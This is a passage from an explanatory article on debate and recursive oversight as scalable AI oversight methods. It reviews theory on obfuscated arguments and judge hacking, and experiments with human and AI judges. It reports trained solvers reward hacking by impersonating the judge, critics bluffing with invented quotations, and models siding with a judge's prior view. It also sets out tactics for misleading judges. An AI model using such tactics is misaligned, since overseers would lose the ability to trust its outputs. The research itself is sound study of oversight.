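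That freedom can also work against the judge. If the judge will believe a particular falsehood no matter what the debaters say, each debater does best by asserting it, and neither has a reason to object. If leading physicists had judged debates in 1880, two well-trained debaters might have agreed that the aether exists.

### From a large question to a small one

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to show how debate can shrink a question. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. The true number is 25, and Alice's count includes 91, which is 7 × 13. Bob asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 above it, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second number, Alice splits that range in turn, and after six splits they are only disputing whether 91 is prime.

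The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and then examine a single number. For primes up to a billion, about 30 splits are enough. Alice can choose where to put the false count, but she can't avoid giving one, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too.

Irving and colleagues state this as a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a fast judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. In ordinary RLHF, where a single AI system proposes answers, the same kind of judge can handle only questions whose answers it can check.

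The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good move. It also assumes that the judge is an algorithm that is chosen to suit the problem and runs without mistakes. We can't choose a human judge this way, and Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy.

Suppose the judge in the example believes that 91 is prime. Bob plays perfectly and leads the debate to the exact error, but the judge still rules for Alice. Bob could have won by adding that 7 × 13 = 91, which the judge can work out. A debate can therefore correct a judge's mistaken belief, but only if it can break the matter into steps that the judge gets right.

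People may well misjudge the steps of an argument. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion instead of by its logic. Bob's best reply to a popular falsehood might depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues think that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit debate in practice, but they don't know whether people are that good. In case people aren't, Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, giving the better ones more weight, taking a majority vote, or finding out which kinds of question people can't judge reliably.

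A single level of ability may not describe a judge well, though, because a judge can be excellent on average and hopeless on one topic. In an early test with handwritten digits and an AI judge, debate made the judge more accurate overall, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the test's rules caused this pattern.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

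A judge who never makes a mistake can still be misled if the opponent can't find the false step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. To find a factor it is enough to search up to the number's square root, so the debater picks some number *X* in that range and argues as follows:

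1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has none between *X* and its square root.
3. Therefore it is prime.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two statements is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test is reliable, but the dishonest one can likewise reply that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

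Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could probably persuade a judge that factoring is much harder than checking the other proof. They worry about long arguments on ordinary subjects. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. The judge will usually see only correct steps, just as they would in a sound argument of the same length.

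They also give a recipe for producing such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, builds on it and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 0.1%. The argument then almost certainly contains a false premise, but the debater doesn't know which one it is. In debates about physics problems, people who tried this succeeded on every problem that Barnes and Christiano studied.

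Some natural defences fail because nobody knows where the flaw is. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, but this doesn't help the honest debater find a false step that the dishonest one can't identify either.

Barnes and Christiano found answers to several other dishonest tactics. One tactic is to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. Their remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, and concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that those debaters have the resources to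 verify.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Under the 2018 theorem, honest debaters might also have to simulate far too many steps, because the number could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater's work grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest one can do exponentially more. For a problem of size 50, that might mean 50² (2,500) steps instead of 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion).

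Their protocols also cover processes that involve chance, which the earlier method for checking simulations couldn't handle. With that method, a dishonest debater could claim, for example, that a coin came up heads 100 times in a row. Each toss is plausible by itself, so checking any single step wouldn't reveal the lie.

Polynomial growth is not always manageable, however. For example, a problem of size *n* might take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps. An AI system might also reach an answer by a shortcut that people can't follow, and the version people could check may be far too long for the system to write out. The debaters then have to explore a small part of an argument that neither has seen in full, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

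*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way until they reach one the judge can decide.

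In the RSA example, Bob can now reject the conclusion without knowing which statement is false. He can give each one a 50% chance of being true. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, and she can't do that unless she knows something about where the factor is.

This protection can prevent honest provers from proving true claims. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps, all of them correct, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being correct. If the steps were independent, his estimates would imply only a 37% chance that all of them hold, yet Alice can hardly show that any single estimate is too low.

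The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates for its subclaims change a little. For such arguments, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent uses. The risk shifts from accepting false claims to failing to confirm true ones, which is usually safer. We don't yet know how many important truths have stable arguments.

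Debate may also work for a different reason than the theory gives. The experiment in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* suggests that the opponent mostly curbs reward hacking. The protocols from 2023 and 2025 address the debaters' limits, but they still need sound human judgement on the small questions where a debate ends.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the human judge as an oracle, meaning a source of answers to small questions that come up in the debate. The oracle may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of all questions, and nobody knows which ones.

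Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may also choose a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of the total, and whenever the debate consults the judge on one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Bob can choose exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and correct the answers. A false claim that depends on the judge's mistakes then fails. So if Alice wins against the best possible Bob, her argument must also hold up with all the judge's mistakes corrected.

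In the prime-counting example, suppose the judge classifies every number up to 100 correctly except 91. With ε at 1%, Bob can replace one answer. He replaces the one for 91, and Alice's false total of 26 fails. Alice can't establish the true total of 25 either, because Bob can always replace one of the answers it depends on. She can still establish that there are at least 20 primes, since replacing one answer can't bring the count below 20.

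More generally, Irving expects Alice to win exactly when she has an argument that withstands errors on any set of questions of that size. This assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. He thinks something useful may still hold when they don't, but he isn't confident. An argument is more likely to survive if it has some redundancy. For example, if three separate pieces of evidence would each prove a claim, Bob has to discredit all three.

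For realistic tasks, the set of questions Bob wants to overrule would be much too large to list. Irving borrows the idea of cross-examination to get around this. At the start of the debate, the developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and later ask Cliff about each question separately. They can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule the judge too often. But Cliff has to work out which of the judge's answers to distrust before anyone knows where the debate will go. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually during the debate but doesn't yet see how to do it.

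### One per cent of which questions?

A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge is asked. In the example, the judge is wrong about one number in a hundred. But once a dishonest Alice learns that the judge accepts 91 as prime, she always counts 91 as her extra prime. Every debate about her total then ends on 91, and the judge gets them all wrong despite being no worse at recognising primes than before.

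Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, which is the questions people normally face, from the induced distribution, which is the questions trained debaters lead the judge to. Even if all the induced questions fell within the judge's blind spot, they might make up less than 1% of the natural ones. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make a debate safe.

Alice can exploit the blind spot without knowing about it beforehand. Suppose it covers 1% of ordinary questions, and Alice can defend a false claim in many ways, each ending on a question picked at random. If she has 100 ways, there is a 63% chance that at least one ends in the blind spot. With 500, the chance is over 99%. Training then reinforces whichever way wins, just as best-of-*n* selection finds the errors that a reward model overrates.

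To limit Bob's power, the developers have to decide which distribution ε refers to. They can observe the induced distribution by watching which questions trained debaters reach. But if the judge is wrong on most of those questions, letting Bob replace 1% of the answers helps very little. An error rate of 1% is easier to believe for the natural distribution, but nobody has a full description of the questions people normally face. With either choice, the developers still have to assume that the judge is right outside the fraction ε.

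#### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε, since many of the questions we would want to ask have no ground truth to check the judge's answers against. He also asked which useful arguments would survive Bob's interference, and offered a pessimistic analogy.

Suppose the oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Alice can't prove the answer herself and has to rely on the oracle. The questions relevant to her program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs, so Bob can replace every relevant answer, and Alice loses even though the oracle was right.

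The same could happen with any specialised subject if ε refers to ordinary questions. Questions about Lojban grammar are surely far less than 1% of what people ask. Bob could overrule a fluent Lojban speaker on all of them, and debate could then establish nothing about Lojban that depends on the speaker's knowledge. This would weaken oversight of new and specialised work, where oversight matters most.

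Irving replied to the question about ε but not to the analogy. He first suggested having larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of questions, then comparing their answers with the judge's. This also requires knowing the relevant distribution, which he admits is hard. As with any answer key, the comparison would also miss mistakes that the teams share with the judge.

His second suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance for error at which the system can still make progress, so developers would at least know how much error they were protected against. They would not know whether that was enough, because the judge's actual error rate may be higher.

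Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that human error depends on the circumstances. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. The debaters can therefore affect ε by how they argue as well as by where they lead the debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. An error rate measured with neutrally worded questions could therefore be lower than the rate in a real debate.

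### Juries

Winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's errors, instead of by being right, is now called judge hacking. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and call for solutions. Carro, Mester and colleagues write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that Voudouris and colleagues make a theoretical case that juries, especially diverse ones, could reduce this risk.

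Using several judges with different blind spots might help. Suppose nine judges are each wrong on 10% of questions and their blind spots are unrelated. A majority of them will be wrong on about one question in 1,100. A dishonest debater who tries lines of argument at random has a 90% chance of finding a weakness in a single judge within 22 attempts, but would need about 2,600 attempts to have the same chance against the majority.

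Judge hacking then takes more than a hundred times as many attempts. A long training run might well include that many, and after the first success the debater no longer has to search at random. A test on typical questions would show the jury's average error rate, which is tiny here, but would reveal little about how the jury would do against a debater who had found the cases it gets wrong. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and his co-authors consider this worst case crucial. A jury has to judge correctly on any claim that a dishonest debater could steer it towards.

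Voudouris and his co-authors also predict that a larger jury is no better when its members share a blind spot. A larger jury can even be worse. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being wrong on a question, the majority of a nine-member jury is wrong 73% of the time, and the majority of a 101-member jury is wrong about 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for the wisdom of groups, applies only when each member is more likely to be right than wrong. Debaters trained to win have a strong incentive to look for questions on which judges are more likely to be wrong.

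Diversity therefore has to mean that the jurors fail on different questions. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how diverse a jury should be, how much weight to give confident jurors, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether a jury should include both people and AI models. Carro and colleagues tested several of these designs, but their debaters argued for assigned statements and were not trained to beat the jury.

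## What have experiments with debate found?

Most experiments with debate use existing AI models without training them to debate. Researchers have two models argue and check whether the judge reaches the right answer more often. In a few experiments, researchers also train the debaters to win, as developers would if they used debate for oversight. A judge who benefits from hearing untrained debaters could still be misled by debaters who have practised on that judge thousands of times.

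Early results depended on what the judge could see, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer QuALITY's reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single debater argues for one answer, right or wrong. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate without a hidden text, and there judges did not consistently do better with debate than on their own. Part of the earlier benefit probably came from evidence the judge lacked rather than from better checking of arguments.

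### People judging untrained debaters

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported 507 human judgements from five experiments. They had written 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten technologies that few people know well. One pair concerned supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it only funded research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable.

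Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. On supersonic flight, one debater pointed to Concorde's passenger service. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

Among the 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the statements. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than in the debate group (58 to 68).

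The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and unusually low scores tend to rise by chance when people answer again. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is more reliable. The pooled final score is clearly better than guessing, whereas the debate group's 53 right answers out of 92 could be luck.

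Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The consultant argued for the false statement in half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In ordinary RLHF, a model usually gives the answer it rates as most likely, so a judge who trusted it would often score higher. Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no subject experts check them.

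#### Panels and shared misconceptions

Before the debate, participants also said what they believed about the broader topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half were wrong. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, giving more weight to confident votes.

| Accuracy before → after | Everyone | Right belief about the topic | Wrong belief about the topic |
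|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judges | 51% → 49% | 60% → 58% | 38% → 34% |
| Debate, single judges | 41% → 58% | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| Debate, panels of three | 45.8% → 65.3% | 72% → 86% | 19% → 44% |

For panels, the last two columns group results by the belief most members held. Debate helped people with the wrong belief the most, but they were still right less than half the time afterwards. Panels in which most members held the right belief scored 86%, compared with 70% for single judges. When most members held the wrong belief, a panel did no better than one person. Each of these columns covers only 36 panels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect if people share a blind spot.

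Weighting the votes by confidence made little difference. The weighted vote was right for 47 of the 72 panels, and a simple majority for 45. Discussion didn't help either. In a separate experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their members' accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

The other study from October 2026, by Liu and colleagues, used detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same facts and had instructions not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics:

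- building later arguments around the facts that the debater had presented at the start;
- logical fallacies;
- professional-sounding jargon;
- extra length.

The opponent's speeches stayed the same. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

On average, the tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, which changed roughly one verdict in twelve. Each tactic's estimated effect was between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. In a subset of 196 people who had explained their verdicts in writing, 121 (62%) sided with the debater who used a tactic, as did about 59% of everyone who read a manipulated debate. The baseline for both figures is 50%, because each side used the tactics equally often.

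The researchers also kept only the rewritten debates that moved the verdict of at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and moved no model's verdict the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for tactics that had already worked on at least one AI judge, not for rhetoric in general. But training would select debaters' tactics in a similar way, since it reinforces whatever wins.

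About 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising a tactic may protect people from it, but participants identified the side after giving their verdicts, and people may be quicker to find bias in a side they have already rejected. Confidence did not predict accuracy in this study. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas in the study by Carro and colleagues, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time.

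Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Differences between the stories, rather than speaking order, could explain this entire gap. There were only four stories, the order was the same in every version of a story, and the true accusation came first in the two that people found easiest.

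Even in the unmanipulated debates, only about 51% of judges named the real culprit. No group read the stories without a debate, so we can't tell whether debate helped these judges a little, made no difference or made them less accurate.

### How both results can be right

The two studies from October 2026 measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tactics. Their findings seem to disagree, but both can be true because a judge can learn from a debate and still be open to manipulation.

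The effects are also of similar size. They may not add up across different tasks, but if they do, a judge who is right 59% of the time after an ordinary debate would be right about 50% of the time if only the dishonest side used the tactics, which would cancel the whole benefit of the debate. If only the honest side used them, the judge would be right about 67% of the time.

Another difference is that debaters in the technology debates could bring in facts many judges presumably didn't know, such as Concorde's passenger service, while those in the detective debates could only reinterpret the facts of the story. The larger benefit in the technology debates fits the earlier finding that debate works best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

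Neither study trained its debaters. If both sides in a debate learned the same tricks, the advantages might cancel out, but they might not when, for example, the truth takes much longer to explain than the falsehood.

### When the judge is another AI system

Developers who use debate for training will probably rely on AI judges for most verdicts, because people are too slow and expensive. The results for AI judges are less encouraging. When Carro and colleagues had AI models judge the technology debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which chance can't explain. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate.

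The researchers also instructed models to hold a right or wrong belief about each topic. Debate mostly reinforced the belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when that belief was wrong and rose slightly, from 91% to 93%, when it was right. Some other models became more accurate whichever belief they started with. The researchers told the models to play a role but also to change their minds for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how a model resolves that conflict.

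Going from three AI judges to seven produced no reliable gain. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

#### When a critic helps

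*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a problem and argue for its solution, while a second copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. In the comparison without a critic, the model argued for its own answer rather than an assigned one, which avoids the artificially weak consultant of other studies.

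The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, scores that give equal weight to judging right and wrong solutions rose by 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right solutions as before. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

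Elasky and colleagues found two differences between these groups. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking. A review of the judge's correct verdicts in one unsuccessful pairing found that it had worked through the problem in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, because it summarised the critic's claims instead. We can't be sure that these two differences caused the outcomes, since there were only five pairings and the stronger models were all in the successful group.

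A single critique was enough, since adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and didn't improve the scores. The judges' accuracy also ended up within 3 points of the critic's. This helps if the critic is reliable, but it also means that the judge picks up the critic's blind spots. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions, which a judge who relied on them would also have approved.

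#### Choosing the side the judge prefers

In the experiments with people described above, the researchers assigned the debaters their sides. The original rules let the debaters choose, so both might pick a falsehood that the judge already believes. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), provides some evidence that models would do this. The researchers first identified which side each of four AI models consistently took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They then described a judge with the opposite view and asked each model to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

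They made this choice without any training to win. It may also have been a poor strategy, because the models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally taken. But the real judge was an AI model instructed to stay objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether flattering a judge who truly holds the opposite view would have worked. The questions also have no correct answers, so the study can't measure how often such debaters would mislead a judge.

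### Training debaters to win

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate by having it argue against itself on QuALITY questions, and judges became more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

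These last results come from a summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with a similar design but harder problems and more capable models. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human rater. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model in training soon overtook it.

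Each round of debate training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, wrote a short critique of it.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its answer. The critic's reward was the share against.

For example, if six out of eight votes were in favour, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. A third version used the answer key as its reward, to show what perfect feedback could achieve. In the other two versions, the researchers used the key only to measure results.

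#### What the critic prevented

The accuracy of the baseline's solutions soon began to fall while its reward kept rising, as in Case B of the constructed example. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, such as comments written as though the judge had already accepted its solution. About 90% of its outputs contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

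With a critic, the solver did not develop this behaviour, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of a gap of less than 5 points between the baseline and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

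They define reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. This measure also detects errors that become harder to see while the model improves. In Case A of the constructed example, the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.07 by *k* = 5, even though accuracy rises. In the debate run, it stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline. That is evidence against both problems, at least when the judge can read the critique, but a person who sees only the solution might still miss those errors.

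The solver learned more slowly in the debate runs, which complicates the comparison. To keep debate training stable, the researchers made the model learn in steps a quarter of the usual size, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly would take longer to discover the judge's weaknesses, so part of the benefit at any given stage of training may come from slower learning instead of from the critic.

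#### What the debaters still exploited

Like the solver, the critic had an incentive to mislead the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped the critic from winning almost every time but left it less room to explain a subtle mistake.

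Some exploitation remained. The critic pointed out missing steps, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Although one version of its instructions included confirming correct solutions, the critic rarely did so late in training because agreement earned it no reward. With the highest word limit, it used bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debate.

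These habits became worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, often inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver's accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. In the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues studied, replies added nothing, perhaps because those critics had not learned to bluff.

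The reward could also overcome bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training against a critic brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. The solver could win more easily by being right than by defending a mistake. The baseline also recovered, but its accuracy then declined again. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely following a prompt.

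In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although in a separate run the same model had learned to classify solutions accurately. So it could learn to recognise correct solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. A judge like this limits what debate can achieve even when an honest critic has found the error.

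### The missing test

Among these studies, those with human judges used untrained debaters, and the recent ones with trained debaters used AI judges and mathematics problems. No experiment has yet trained debaters with human judges on tasks that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues call whether their results extend to such tasks the most important open question about their work. They also warn that plausible but false arguments may be much harder to recognise in those tasks than in mathematics.

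An answer key helps researchers even when the reward doesn't depend on it. With one, the team at Google DeepMind could try limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and check how each affected accuracy. Without one, developers would have no direct way to tell which limits kept the judge accurate. They would notice a critic that won nearly every debate, but they might not notice one that used the tactics from the detective debates to change one verdict in twelve.

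Human judges, unlike a fixed AI judge, couldn't read every debate in a long training run, so developers would probably need a reward model, which would add its own errors. But people can learn to recognise a tactic after seeing it many times, whereas the judge in the mathematics experiment could be exploited in the same ways throughout.

Researchers could score such an experiment by using questions they can answer only with later evidence, and measuring how often false claims won at several points in training.

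## Does splitting a task into checkable parts remove the blind spot?

In a debate, the judge examines only the points that the debaters dispute, while recursive oversight splits the whole judgement among AI helpers. Splitting can remove errors that reviewers make because a task is too long for them, but by itself it won't remove errors that they would also make on a short question.

### Two ways to build up a judgement

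Suppose a city receives a 100-page proposal for a new transit system and wants to know the biggest risks. An official could read any one page carefully but can't keep all 100 in mind. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method for such questions called iterated amplification:

1. The official breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether the cost estimate is realistic and whether the trains can carry the expected passengers.
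2. Copies of an AI system answer the smaller questions, and the official combines their answers.
3. Training teaches the system to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
4. The improved system becomes the new helper, and the process repeats with harder questions.

At first the system's answers are useless, so the official can answer only questions that need no help. The system learns to copy those answers, which lets the official use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To save the official's time, a second model learns to imitate how the official splits questions and combines answers. If everything works, the final system approximates what a very large team of copies of the official would conclude, although nobody has read the whole proposal.

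*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which uses the helpers to produce ratings instead of answers. Suppose the city wants an AI system to write the proposal. Developers first train assistants for narrow jobs that people can judge, such as checking the sums or summarising a chapter. People then rely on the assistants' work to rate whole proposals, and developers use these ratings to train the system that writes the proposals. That system can later help people rate something harder, such as a transport plan for the whole region.

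Both methods assume that each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Christiano and colleagues think even a small improvement would be enough for amplification, such as ten copies working together doing 10% better than one. But Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question whether the assumption holds for hard-to-supervise research tasks, because some of the parts will be judgement calls on which experts disagree. For example, an answer to "How many people will use this line in 2050?" is not obviously easier to judge than the whole proposal.

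In the 2018 experiments with amplification, a hand-written program took the official's place, so the results don't settle this question. In one of five tasks, the system had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle. The program split this into finding the position about halfway through and then continuing from there. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, whereas the system trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

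However, the program always received correct facts at the lowest level, such as where a single shuffle moves an item. The experiments therefore show that a system can learn to build on reliable small answers, but they do not show what happens when those answers are wrong in a consistent direction.

### How errors build up

If the conclusion depends on all 100 pages, and a reviewer has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If five independent reviewers decide each page by majority, they will misjudge a given page about once in 100,000 times. The chance of a mistake anywhere in the proposal then falls to about 0.1%, so a few extra reviewers per page are enough to correct nearly all careless mistakes.

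Voting does not remove a blind spot that all the reviewers share. If half of the 1% error rate per page comes from errors that all five reviewers share, each page still has a 0.5% chance of a wrong verdict, and the chance of at least one wrong verdict in 100 pages is 39%, no matter how many such reviewers vote.

Some conclusions are less fragile because they don't depend on every part being right. The total cost might be the sum of 100 estimates of similar size. If each estimate is off by about 10% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by about 1%. But if the reviewers share the same optimism and approve every estimate at 10% too low, the total is also 10% too low, however finely the city divides the project.

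Errors can also build up from one level of the recursion to the next. In the shuffling task, each answer depends on two correct answers from the level below. If the system were right 99% of the time at the lowest of five levels and added no new errors at later levels, it would be right only 85% of the time at the top, assuming the errors were independent. In the experiment, Christiano and colleagues saw only a slight loss of accuracy per level, so the build-up isn't inevitable.

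Leike and colleagues call the accumulation of errors an important open question. They suggest using several helpers at once, or training helpers to look for mistakes, to remove small mistakes before they reach the next level. This would work for mistakes that at least one helper can recognise.

#### Errors that belong to no single part

Some errors are visible only when the parts are compared. Chapter 3 of the proposal might use a forecast of 40,000 passengers a day, so that fares cover the running costs, while chapter 7 includes only enough trains for 25,000, which keeps the purchase price down. Either figure could be reasonable on its own, so reviewers who each read one chapter would approve both chapters.

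Someone has to compare a proposal's pages to find contradictions between them, but 100 pages form 4,950 pairs, and some contradictions involve three or more pages. A good reviewer would know which pages to compare, but that takes an overview of the whole proposal, which splitting the task was supposed to make unnecessary. The parts may also share an uncertain assumption, and according to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine such parts.

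The division can also leave something out. Leike and colleagues warn that it must be exhaustive, because training may make any aspect that nobody assesses worse. If nobody asks about noise, for example, the system might learn to make its proposals cheaper by running the tracks past bedroom windows. They suggest having one AI system propose a list of questions and another suggest what is missing. That should catch many omissions, but not those that both systems and the person supervising them overlook.

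### AI critics

Researchers have tested AI helpers most directly as critics of another model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a critic on flaws that people had pointed out in summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in new summaries, with or without eight suggestions from the critic. People who saw the suggestions listed about 50% more flaws.

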